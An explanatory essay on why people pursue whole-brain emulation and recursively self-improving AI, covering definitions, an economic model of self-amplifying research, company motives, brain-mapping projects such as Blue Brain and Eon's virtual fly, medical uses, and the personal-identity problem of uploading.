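# Why build a whole-brain emulation or a self-improving machine intelligence? The motives behind the projects

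## What is being built, and what counts as a motive for building it?

A whole-brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI improves AI, and the improved AI then does the next round. Either could produce software that does the work of a human mind. An emulation would do so by copying an existing mind, while a self-improving system would develop its own abilities, which might go well beyond human ones.

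As of late 2026, nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The largest finished brain map, of a male fruit fly, covers about 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Leading companies, by contrast, have announced self-improving AI as a goal, and their models already write code and run experiments for the next models, while people choose the direction of the research.

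### Copying a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave the account of emulation that researchers still work from. It breaks down into five steps.

1. Scan. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. Interpret. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. People correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them, along with estimates of what type each cell is and how it behaves.
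3. Model. Programmers write equations for how every neuron and synapse changes from moment to moment. The simplest treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs and fires past a threshold. More detailed ones track the ion channels in its membrane.
4. Run. A computer steps the whole model forward in time. For mammal brains, memory and the links between processors are now tighter limits than raw processing speed.
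5. Embody. A brain needs something to sense and something to move, so the builders connect the model to a robot or to a simulated body in a simulated world.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) add recording the living brain's activity as a step before the scan. A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how they fire, so modellers need recordings to set the numbers in their equations and to check the resulting model.

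Brain simulation is a much wider term. It takes in any computer model of neural tissue, including a generic patch of cortex that never belonged to any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues draw the line by causes. On their definition a simulation need only match the outputs of the original, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, though, and it will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or find none. (The virtual fruit fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) runs on a real connectome but largely lacks learning and hormones, so it falls well short of a full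 emulation.)

The artificial neural networks behind today's chatbots are even further from whole-brain emulation. They use the idea of simple units joined by adjustable connections, but the strengths of those connections come from training on data rather than from scanning a brain.

How good the copy has to be depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom rank several criteria for success. Near the bottom is a database of a brain's parts, which would help researchers even if nobody ever ran it. Above that come a model that behaves like a typical member of the species, and then one recognisable as a particular individual. They list three more criteria but set them aside as too hard to define precisely: filling a human social role such as a job, being conscious, and being the same person as the original. A drug researcher might need only the model of a typical member of the species, while an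 employer would want one that could do a job. Uploading means emulating a person's brain with the aim that the person lives on in the software. This requires the emulation to be the same person as the original, which no experiment could obviously establish.

Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that builders could copy a brain without understanding how it works as a whole, as long as they had a list of its parts and the rules by which those parts interact. If so, a scientist who wanted to explain thought might get a working brain in a computer and still lack an explanation.

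### AI that improves AI

People use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, have sorted the usage. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply the term whenever a model helps make better models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, require a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and add, "We are not there yet." Clark has used the term more loosely elsewhere. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes a newsletter in which Clark distinguishes this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, where AI companies only see their own productivity compound.

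A programmer who uses last year's model to write training code for this year's is doing RSI in the loosest sense. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have worked this way for years. The "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 goes further, carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Yang, an interviewee in Der Spiegel (2026), sets a test at the far end of the range. A truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out all the smaller tasks itself. Yang thinks today's models fail this test because people still pick which part of the code to improve and the models do not evaluate their own results well.

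Whose motives are relevant depends on how RSI is defined. On the loosest definition, nearly every AI developer already practises it, because programmers like tools that save time. On the strictest, nobody has achieved it, and the question is who is trying. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI, like many other companies, as pursuing RSI, and its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI focuses its research towards it. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision, which Favaro and Clark would not count as full RSI. The same document says that rapid RSI is not necessarily an outcome to pursue. So OpenAI is already practising RSI, working towards it, or undecided about it, depending on the definition. Any claim that a company "wants RSI" is hard to assess unless it specifies whether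 people would still direct the loop.

The intelligence explosion is a separate, older idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task "could design even better machines". Those machines would design better ones in turn, and Good thought machine ability would "unquestionably" grow far beyond human ability.

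It need not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when improvement feeds on itself strongly enough to speed up without any extra people or chips. Let $A$ stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot{A}$ for the rate at which researchers improve them, and $C$ for what the resulting AI can do. Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage change in its first subscript that a one percent rise in the second brings about. The condition is

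$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, which in most industries is well below one because good ideas get harder to find. The second is the feedback through AI itself, in which better algorithms make more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. If the sum is below one, growth slows unless somebody keeps adding resources. On a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that for the sum to reach one, each one-point gain on a common index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9% and rising. Their estimate is loose, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

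Fast progress is poor evidence of whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a second modelling paper, argues that AI can advance quickly for other reasons, and that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. A company can therefore want the feedback loop without wanting an intelligence explosion, since even a 9% return is a gain.

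### Why feasibility is not enough

Some people want to build a thing just to show that it can be done, and that may be enough for a small project. A student can model a worm's nervous system out of curiosity. But a project that costs billions needs the consent of investors, boards or legislators, who all have other feasible uses for the money.

Emulating a human brain would cost too much for anyone to do it just to prove that it is possible. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and running the emulation would cost more. The price per neuron will presumably keep falling, though mammal neurons are also larger and harder to trace.

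The field's history also suggests that believing emulation is feasible is not enough to get people to build it. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that emulation seemed achievable by extrapolating existing technology. Seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world were working directly on it. Feasibility was never really established, since it is still unknown which biological details an emulation could safely leave out. But Sandberg and Bostrom expected that even with proof of feasibility, firms would want a plausible path to profit and some assurance of owning what they developed before investing heavily.

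### Three answers to "why build it?"

Suppose a biologist joins an AI company because she wants cures. The company wants revenue, and any firm in its market that stops improving its models soon falls behind. The desire for cures, the desire for revenue and the pressure of competition are all true explanations of why the company is building AI that improves AI.

Hers is a stated reason, which is what a builder says the project is for. The revenue is an incentive, a reward or penalty that favours building whether or not anyone cites it. The market adds competitive pressure, the push to build because rivals will, even where all of them would prefer that nobody did. Incentive and pressure are easy to confuse because both involve money, but a company with no rivals would still have the incentive, since cheaper research is worth having, and would be free to take its time.

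One way to distinguish the three motives is to imagine removing each in turn. If someone else found the cures tomorrow, the biologist might leave, and the company would hire a replacement. If customers stopped paying, the work would need another source of funding or would have to shrink, however sincere she was. If every rival verifiably stopped, the company could still earn the revenue but would lose much less by waiting. Anthropic says it expects that it would also slow down or pause in that last case. No one can check that yet, because there is no way to verify such a halt.

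The categories overlap in practice, because people sometimes name the pressure they are under. Pachocki hopes that AI will develop new therapies, much as the biologist does. He also writes that OpenAI concentrates on RSI because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier" of AI research, then adds that greatly accelerating such research may not be the right thing for the field to do collectively. This reads like a frank description of competitive pressure from someone inside it, but a reader can't be sure from the statement alone, because someone who wanted to go ahead anyway and preferred to blame the competition would say the same thing.

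If the biologist moves to a laboratory that maps brains, she still wants cures, but the revenue is distant and no competitor is about to emulate a human brain first. Sandberg and Bostrom found weak drivers and few researchers for the techniques that only emulation needs. Her stated reason, finding cures, therefore has to provide most of the motivation, which may be part of why the field is so small.

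### What the evidence can show

Mission statements and essays are the easiest evidence to find and to produce. They show which reasons a builder is willing to defend in public, and critics can compare them with the builder's later behaviour. But they are poor evidence of which reasons matter most to the builder, since the biologist's company would put cures on its home page whether cures were its first reason or its fifth.

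Budgets are a better guide to priorities, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project that counts as news in brain mapping. Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. A valuation is not a budget, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest where investors see a return. But budgets rarely reveal purpose, because a company can use the same chips to search for drugs or train a coding assistant.

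Securities filings are fairly reliable on revenue, costs and ownership because misleading investors carries legal penalties. But companies write them for shareholders and lawyers, so a filing can document the company's incentive in detail and omit what the biologist cares about. Court records can reveal more about private motives, since they can include testimony under oath and emails that nobody wrote for publication. They exist only where somebody sued, though, and the lawyers on each side pick the passages that help them.

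Surveys reach ordinary staff, whose reasons may differ from the founders', but they rely on self-report. People can misjudge their own motives, just as they can misjudge their own output. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research employees on how much AI had multiplied their output, it concluded that the true gain was probably somewhat lower than they thought.

An actor's conduct is the strongest evidence of its motives when it involves a sacrifice, but even then it needs careful interpretation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, and the computing power it used for that kind of training fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than a mission statement. In August, when new security rules restricted work on one class of its models, other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. The restriction was real, but the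 total computing power in the training work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed that week.

A single act can also fit several motives. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report, commissioned by Anthropic, in which METR estimated how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies develop similar techniques. The motive could have been ordinary commercial secrecy or caution about spreading a dangerous method. The redaction also came shortly before the planned share sale, when the company had an obvious interest in how investors saw its progress.

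There is much less conduct to interpret for brain emulation. Nobody has built a human emulation, so no company has had to choose between selling one and holding it back. The evidence is mostly what people say they would want from one.

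## What do neuroscience and medicine want from an emulated brain?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap opens with reasons for studying whole-brain emulation, most of them about research. Computational neuroscientists already try to model neurons and brain systems accurately, so an emulation would be the logical end of their work. Building one would teach them about the brain, and the finished emulation would be an ideal test bed. Engineers could use partial results in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. Even if emulation is far off, it might give the field a goal. The other reasons are the economic effect of copyable brains, backup copies of individual people, a new form of human enhancement, and a practical test for theories of mind and personal identity.

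That list has no separate entry for treating disease, but the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues does include it. The report says that many scientists want to see how perception, memory and decisions arise from circuits, while clinicians want a quick way to try out neurological and psychiatric treatments. Others hope that AI built like a brain would be easier to align with human values. Max Schons, a co-author of the report, was initially motivated by that hope, but Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* puts scientific discovery first and treats the safety argument as now doubtful.

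Building a working model of a brain is a hard test of whether anyone understands its parts. A neuroscientist may have a good account of how one neuron fires and how one synapse strengthens, and still be missing something that matters when 100,000 neurons run together. If the model behaves unlike the animal, the failure may point to the missing piece. Researchers have the complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* but have never managed to reproduce its brain activity on a computer. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT, concludes from this in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that wiring alone does not contain enough information. Schons attributes the failure partly to limited measurements. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's 300 or so neurons, and only while the worm is held still, so modellers have had little data to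 fit their equations to.

The other scientific attraction is access to the whole brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In an emulation, a researcher could record every spike, stop the brain, delete one synapse and run the same second again. An experiment on a living animal can't be repeated exactly, because the first run changes the animal.

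### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with a supercomputer from IBM. He wanted to rebuild the brain from its components, beginning with a small column of rat cortex. In 2009 he told a TED audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The Swiss government paid most of the cost, around 20 million Swiss francs a year for much of the 2010s.

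The project's best-known result appeared in the journal *Cell* in 2015. Markram and colleagues had measured neurons from many young rats, sorted them into types and placed about 31,000 model neurons in a virtual block of cortex smaller than a grain of rice. They did not have the real wiring, so the result was a simulation rather than an emulation. An algorithm put synapses where the branches of neighbouring cells came close enough to touch, and the team checked the wiring against statistics from real tissue. Without being tuned to do so, the model reproduced some patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in living tissue, which is the kind of test needed when the motive is scientific. But the block had no eyes, whiskers or muscles, so nobody could test whether it perceived or decided anything. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, still far from simulating a human brain.

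By then Markram had also taken the idea to the European Union. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of its two "flagship" research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Under its proposal, neuroscientists would get a simulation that brought their scattered data together, doctors would get a new classification of brain diseases from pooled hospital records, and the computer industry would get chips modelled on neurons. A large public project probably needs such a coalition, but its partners then have different ideas of what the money is for.

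The coalition broke within a year. In 2014 the leadership removed much of cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from the project's core plan. About 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter of protest, according to *The fly in the digital machine* (2026). They called the project's approach too narrow, warned of a serious risk that it would fail, and threatened to boycott it unless the Commission reviewed its science and management. Many of the signatories wanted to understand the brain as much as Markram did, but they doubted that researchers knew enough about it for a giant simulation to be informative, and they thought the money could be better spent.

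A mediation committee reported in 2015 and largely agreed with them. The project replaced its three-person executive, brought cognitive neuroscience back and shifted to building shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million, two thirds of it from the EU. Its main legacy was EBRAINS, an online service that offers researchers brain atlases, data and simulation software. The project failed at its original aim of simulating a human brain. Researchers use what it made instead, though funders might have got an atlas and a data service for less money by funding them directly. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reviews the large brain projects of that period and concludes that governance and clarity of vision matter, and that both can be visible early on.

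### A fly in a simulated body

The fruit fly is an easier target because its wiring diagram is complete. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The company later explained how the virtual fly worked.

1. The team began with a published connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections.
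2. They used an existing model, by Philip Shiu and colleagues, that treats every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Each has a voltage $V$ that rises with input $I$ from other neurons and leaks back towards a resting level at a speed set by $\tau$:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + I$$

When $V$ crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Software had predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter from the microscope images, and this prediction determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

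3. Events in the virtual world switch on the matching sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates the touch neurons of the antennae.
4. The program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. One pair steers, another neuron sets forward speed, and another extends the mouthparts.
5. Those few signals go to a simulated body with 87 joints. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, work out how to move the legs.
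6. The body's new position changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds.

Eon Systems' simulated fly cannot learn, and hunger and mating state do not affect it. Its visual system runs, but the team calls the activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. The team also chose by hand how strongly a given brain signal turns the body. They describe the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, on which people can test ways of connecting a brain model to a body. It might also help predict what particular command neurons do. They say it does not prove that wiring alone is enough to produce a fly's behaviour.

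The first publicity was much bolder. The announcement, as carried in Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, described several behaviours driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in a post quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). Neuroscientists objected quickly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, on the forum LessWrong, asks how the brain model could have controlled the body when it seemed to lack a spinal cord. (An insect's equivalent is the nerve cord, which trained controllers replace in Eon's fly.) Aran Nayebi, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said the company was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain. Even Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, published a rebuttal, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*,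 which asks the field to agree on success criteria. The neuroscientist Alexander Bates told The Verge that strong framing can help with fundraising, which would give a company an incentive to present a test bed as an upload.

Bing Brunton, Elliott Abe and colleagues demonstrated the technical objection two weeks later in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network with the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly's body and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a network's settings to earn more reward. The network learned to move the fly convincingly. Worms have no legs, so the behaviour came from the training and the body model. A video of a walking fly is therefore weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. The comparison with Eon's fly is not exact, because Eon trained only the leg controllers and not the brain, but those controllers produce much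 of the walking.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a better test in October. Their connectome covers the 172,433 neurons of the brain and nerve cord, and they did not train it. Fixed rules turned smells and approaching objects into sensory activity, and turned the firing of leg neurons into steps. They then compared the real wiring with a scrambled version in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. The fly with the real wiring reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, and the scrambled one reached 18%. When they replayed the first fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. This experiment was possible only in a model, because nobody could scramble a living fly's brain in this way.

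The model's failures were at least as informative. Minnick and colleagues wrote down in advance how 15 known pathways should behave, and seven behaved that way. In a real fly, a large neuron sets off the escape jump by driving a motor neuron. In the model, the signal did not get across, because the two cells communicate mainly through electrical junctions, which the connectome leaves out. It got through once the researchers added an electrical link by hand. An odour also activated 68% of the cells in the model's memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. To fix this, the researchers had to reduce one class of synapse to about a seventh of its measured strength. The model could then learn to avoid an odour through a simple rule that weakened certain synapses.

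Extra drive to the legs on one side turned the model fly away from that side, whereas the steering neuron that produces this drive turns a real fly towards that side. The model still found the food, so a brain model can produce the right behaviour while some of its parts work backwards. Researchers who want to understand the brain therefore have to check the parts as well as the behaviour.

### Would a perfect copy explain the brain?

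*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. The system was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple computers and Atari games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and turned the tracing into a simulation that plays the original games. Jonas and Kording therefore had what researchers who want to emulate brains hope for, a working copy made from images, with all 3,510 transistors open to inspection. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

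They disabled the transistors one at a time. Some losses stopped only one of the games, because that game relied on something simple the transistor did, like helping to add two numbers. A neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that the transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*. They also looked for transistors whose switching followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, as researchers look for neurons that respond to particular sights. They found some, but these had no special role in producing the picture. Averaging the activity of whole regions gave rhythms that resembled brain waves but explained little. A statistical method for finding shared patterns picked out the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the chip is organised into registers that hold numbers and circuits that do arithmetic on them.

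Supporters of emulation can reply that researchers could probe an emulated brain at will. The microprocessor study partly undercuts this argument, because Jonas and Kording could record everything and break anything, and it didn't help much. But they mostly used methods that neuroscientists had developed for brains they could barely access. They could instead have isolated one small circuit, fed it every possible pair of inputs and tabulated the outputs. For an adder, the table would have shown that the circuit was adding. Researchers could do this in an emulation but can't do it in a living brain.

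The reply works only if researchers can guess which circuit to cut out. Engineers divided the 6502 into parts with separate jobs. An evolved brain need not be divided so neatly, and a human brain has about 25 million times as many neurons as the chip has transistors. Schons quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." By that standard, understanding something requires being able to create it. The argument for emulation would need the converse, that whoever creates a brain understands it. But the people who copied the 6502 from photographs could have done so without knowing what a register was.

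### Stanford's digital twin

A doctor may care less about explanation, since a model that reliably predicts what a brain will do could be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Several teams are now trying to build such models by training artificial neural networks on large amounts of brain data, much as AI companies train language models on text. Meta, for example, trained TRIBE v2 on brain recordings from more than 700 volunteers, and the model predicts the activity a brain scan will show in response to sights, sounds and language. Meta says it is doing this work to help treat neurological conditions and to improve AI.

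Stanford announced the most ambitious of these plans on November 2, 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers intend to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. The main donors are the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary. The philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai is also contributing, and Stanford would not disclose the amounts. Volunteers will lie in a powerful MRI scanner, which locates brain activity to within about a millimetre but is slow. They will also wear a helmet of magnetic sensors, which is faster but less precise about location. A week later, Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit anyone.

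According to the project's own page, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the model is for research into how the brain works in the near term. Longer term, it could help doctors understand brain disorders, distinguish between patients and test treatments. Daniel Yamins, a psychologist and computer scientist, gave Chan the example of a doctor deciding where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one.

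The Transmitter reports doubts about the model's scientific use and its feasibility, including doubts about the level of detail. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge scans of this kind too coarse for emulation. The Stanford team hypothesizes that a model made to match both kinds of recording and the person's behaviour will infer finer detail than either recording contains, rivalling what surgeons could get from implanted electrodes. But many arrangements of neurons could produce the same scan, so the extra detail might be wrong even where the model's predictions are right.

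In November, Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* the old question of whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). They also discussed whether an explanation requires modelling the body. The distinction between prediction and explanation has practical consequences for Yamins's question. A network trained only on data from healthy volunteers watching films has no obvious way to predict what an electrode or a drug would do to a depressed patient. It would need either data from treated patients or internal mechanisms that match the causal ones in the brain.

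Even if it worked perfectly, Stanford's model would reproduce a brain's responses without copying its neurons. That would make it a simulation on Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, not a whole-brain emulation. It is also not clearly a digital twin, because the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reserves "digital twin brain" for a model of one specific person that researchers keep updating with new measurements.

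### Does medicine need a whole brain?

A partial model would be enough for most treatments that researchers now have in view. Surgeons who operate on severe epilepsy, for example, need to know where a patient's seizures start. Viktor Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille, working partly within the Human Brain Project, divide the patient's brain into a hundred or more regions and describe each with a few equations, without modelling individual neurons. They take the connections between regions from the patient's own scans and adjust the model until its seizures resemble the recorded ones. French hospitals put the method into a clinical trial planned for 356 patients.

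Other partial models are meant to help explain learning and mental illness. Stanford HAI's *Digital twins offer insights into brains struggling with math* describes a study of 45 children aged seven to nine, 21 of whom had a mathematical learning disability. Researchers trained a separate neural network to reproduce each child's right and wrong answers, then looked inside the networks for the causes of the errors. Andreas Tolias and colleagues built a model of the mouse visual cortex from the brain activity of mice watching action films, in work connected with a cortex map that a US intelligence agency helped to fund. Tolias told Stanford Medicine (2025) that an accurate model lets scientists run many more experiments and then try the most promising ones in a real brain. This is the access argument again, applied to a model of only part of the cortex.

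More detail can even make a model harder to use. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) compares large models built from individual spiking neurons with simpler ones that describe the average activity of whole populations. The large models are much harder to interpret and to fit to a particular patient because they have many more settings. Schons describes an extreme case from 2024, when researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, and the researchers had to guess the connections between neurons from an MRI scan of one author's brain.

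A whole-brain emulation would also be limited as personal medicine because the patient would have to be dead before the scan, so it could help only other patients. A drug company might still want one as a standard test subject, but it would need to include the brain's chemistry as well as its wiring. Most psychiatric drugs act on receptors and transporters, and the neurons in Eon's fly have neither, only a voltage and a threshold. Building an emulation with enough molecular detail to test drugs would take much more work than building one that could walk and eat.

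The best medical case for emulating a whole brain is probably in psychiatry. Depression affects sleep, appetite, attention and mood together, and a model of one region can't show whether a treatment made a patient's life better. *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) says that most current whole-brain models only describe a person's brain activity, and presents one in which researchers can also intervene. That model still covers only particular tasks and networks, and is far from simulating a patient with moods. A complete emulation might have moods, and then testing an antidepressant on it would mean first making it depressed or keeping it that way. Even for the fly, Andregg says that nobody knows what it experiences and that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously.

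Researchers could avoid some of that difficulty by emulating mice, and Eon plans to attempt a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. The emulation would give drug developers a cheaper and more convenient version of an animal they already use. But many treatments that work in mice fail in people, and even a perfect emulation of a mouse would have that limitation. Mineault, who reviewed a decade of big neuroscience projects, also finds that turning results into treatments is still hard.

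## Who wants to upload a mind in order to survive death?

An emulation made from a dead patient's brain comes too late to treat that patient. Some people want one anyway, because they hope that the emulation would be them. Some of these people hope that emulation arrives while they are alive. Others expect to die first and want somebody to preserve their brains until it does. Both groups rely on the same argument, which has three premises:

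1. What matters in a person is a pattern in the brain, which holds their memories and character. The particular atoms are replaceable.
2. Somebody can record that pattern in enough detail.
3. Running the recorded pattern on a computer continues the person's life. It does more than create someone very similar.

### Is a person a pattern?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from heart operations in which surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, point out that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Whatever stores these must therefore persist without electrical activity, and the obvious candidate is the brain's physical structure. But the activity resumes in the same living brain, so these cases can't show that the pattern would work in another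 material.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, explains why an emulation of a dead person might not be conscious. A belief is plausibly any state that perception causes and that combines with desires to produce action, and software could have such states. It is much less clear that the experience of seeing green is also just a matter of causes and effects that software could reproduce. On biological theories of consciousness, experience depends on the living tissue itself, so an emulation could talk and remember exactly like the dead person yet feel nothing. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, describes a related view that an emulation might need special hardware whose parts interact physically as neurons do.

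### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

Nobody has yet read a specific memory out of a dead brain. Two small nonprofits, the Carboncopies Foundation and the Brain Preservation Foundation, are offering $100,000 to the first team that decodes a non-trivial memory, or another learned function, from a static map of synapses. According to Carboncopies (2025), they also awarded $25,000 to each of four papers in November 2025 for progress towards this goal.

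Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists on whether it is possible in principle. The sample included 33 who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and 279 who had abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. The survey asked them to imagine a laboratory animal's brain after technically perfect aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in which a fixative binds the brain's proteins in place and a kind of antifreeze then lets technicians cool the brain without ice forming. The main median estimates were as follows.

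| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Would the brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could an emulation made from it reproduce the animal's long-term memory behaviour, using activity recordings only from other animals of the species? | 40% |
| Could it do so with recordings from the same animal's brain cells? | 62% |
| By what year is a human emulation as likely as not? | About 2125 |

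The first median falls between two clusters of answers, around 10% and 75%. The engram researchers were more doubtful than the others, with a median of 30% against 50%, but the group was so small that the difference could be due to chance. About 70% of participants agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections and synaptic strengths, but only 46% agreed that anyone could, even in principle, read a specific memory from a complete snapshot of the brain's structure, and 32% disagreed.

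These are opinions from the 12% of engram researchers and 7% of conference authors who replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not especially attract believers in uploading. The survey team is not neutral, since Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on how and why to "abolish death". But the results do little to promote uploading. The median participant gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, so most people alive today would need preservation to have any hope of it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) suggests, more optimistically, that human emulation might happen within our lifetime.

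Newer evidence is hard to interpret. Carboncopies' *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* lists a 2026 paper in *Science* by Lin and colleagues, in which mice kept their memories after a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses in the hippocampus. This is encouraging for anyone whose brain is likely to suffer some damage before preservation, but awkward for anyone who hopes to read memories from a map of synapses, because the mice apparently did not need half of them.

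The survey also does not address the third premise. A neuroscientist could be certain that an emulation would have all of a dead person's memories and still consider it a different person.

### The problem of two copies

Suppose a scanner could record a person's brain without harming it, and an emulation with the same memories then woke up in a computer. The original person would still die one day, and would probably find little comfort in knowing that the emulation would live on. The emulation would have been exactly the same if the scan had killed the original, so it is hard to see how that death could mean that the person survives as the emulation.

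Running two emulations turns this into a problem of logic. Call the original $O$ and the emulations $A$ and $B$. If $O$ survives as both, then

$$O = A \ \text{and}\ O = B \;\Rightarrow\; A = B$$

But $A$ and $B$ are different people. They can argue with each other, and an operator could delete one and leave the other running. So $O$ can't be both, and since they are equally good copies, there is no reason to identify $O$ with one rather than the other.

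The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted this reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose that $O$ would have survived if only $A$ existed. Starting up $B$ in another room doesn't change the relation between $O$ and $A$, so whatever was worth having in that relation must remain, even though $O$ and $A$ no longer count as the same person. For Parfit, what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to their later self. He thought that having one's body destroyed and a replica built on Mars would be about as good as ordinary survival.

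Parfit's answer is a good one for somebody who already thinks that a single copy would be enough. Somebody who thinks a person is a living human animal will say that $O$ died in the scanner, however many copies there are. Parfit also thought that ordinary survival amounts to nothing more than this continuity, and believing this made his own death seem less bad to him. A reader he persuaded might therefore accept uploading but want it less as a way to survive.

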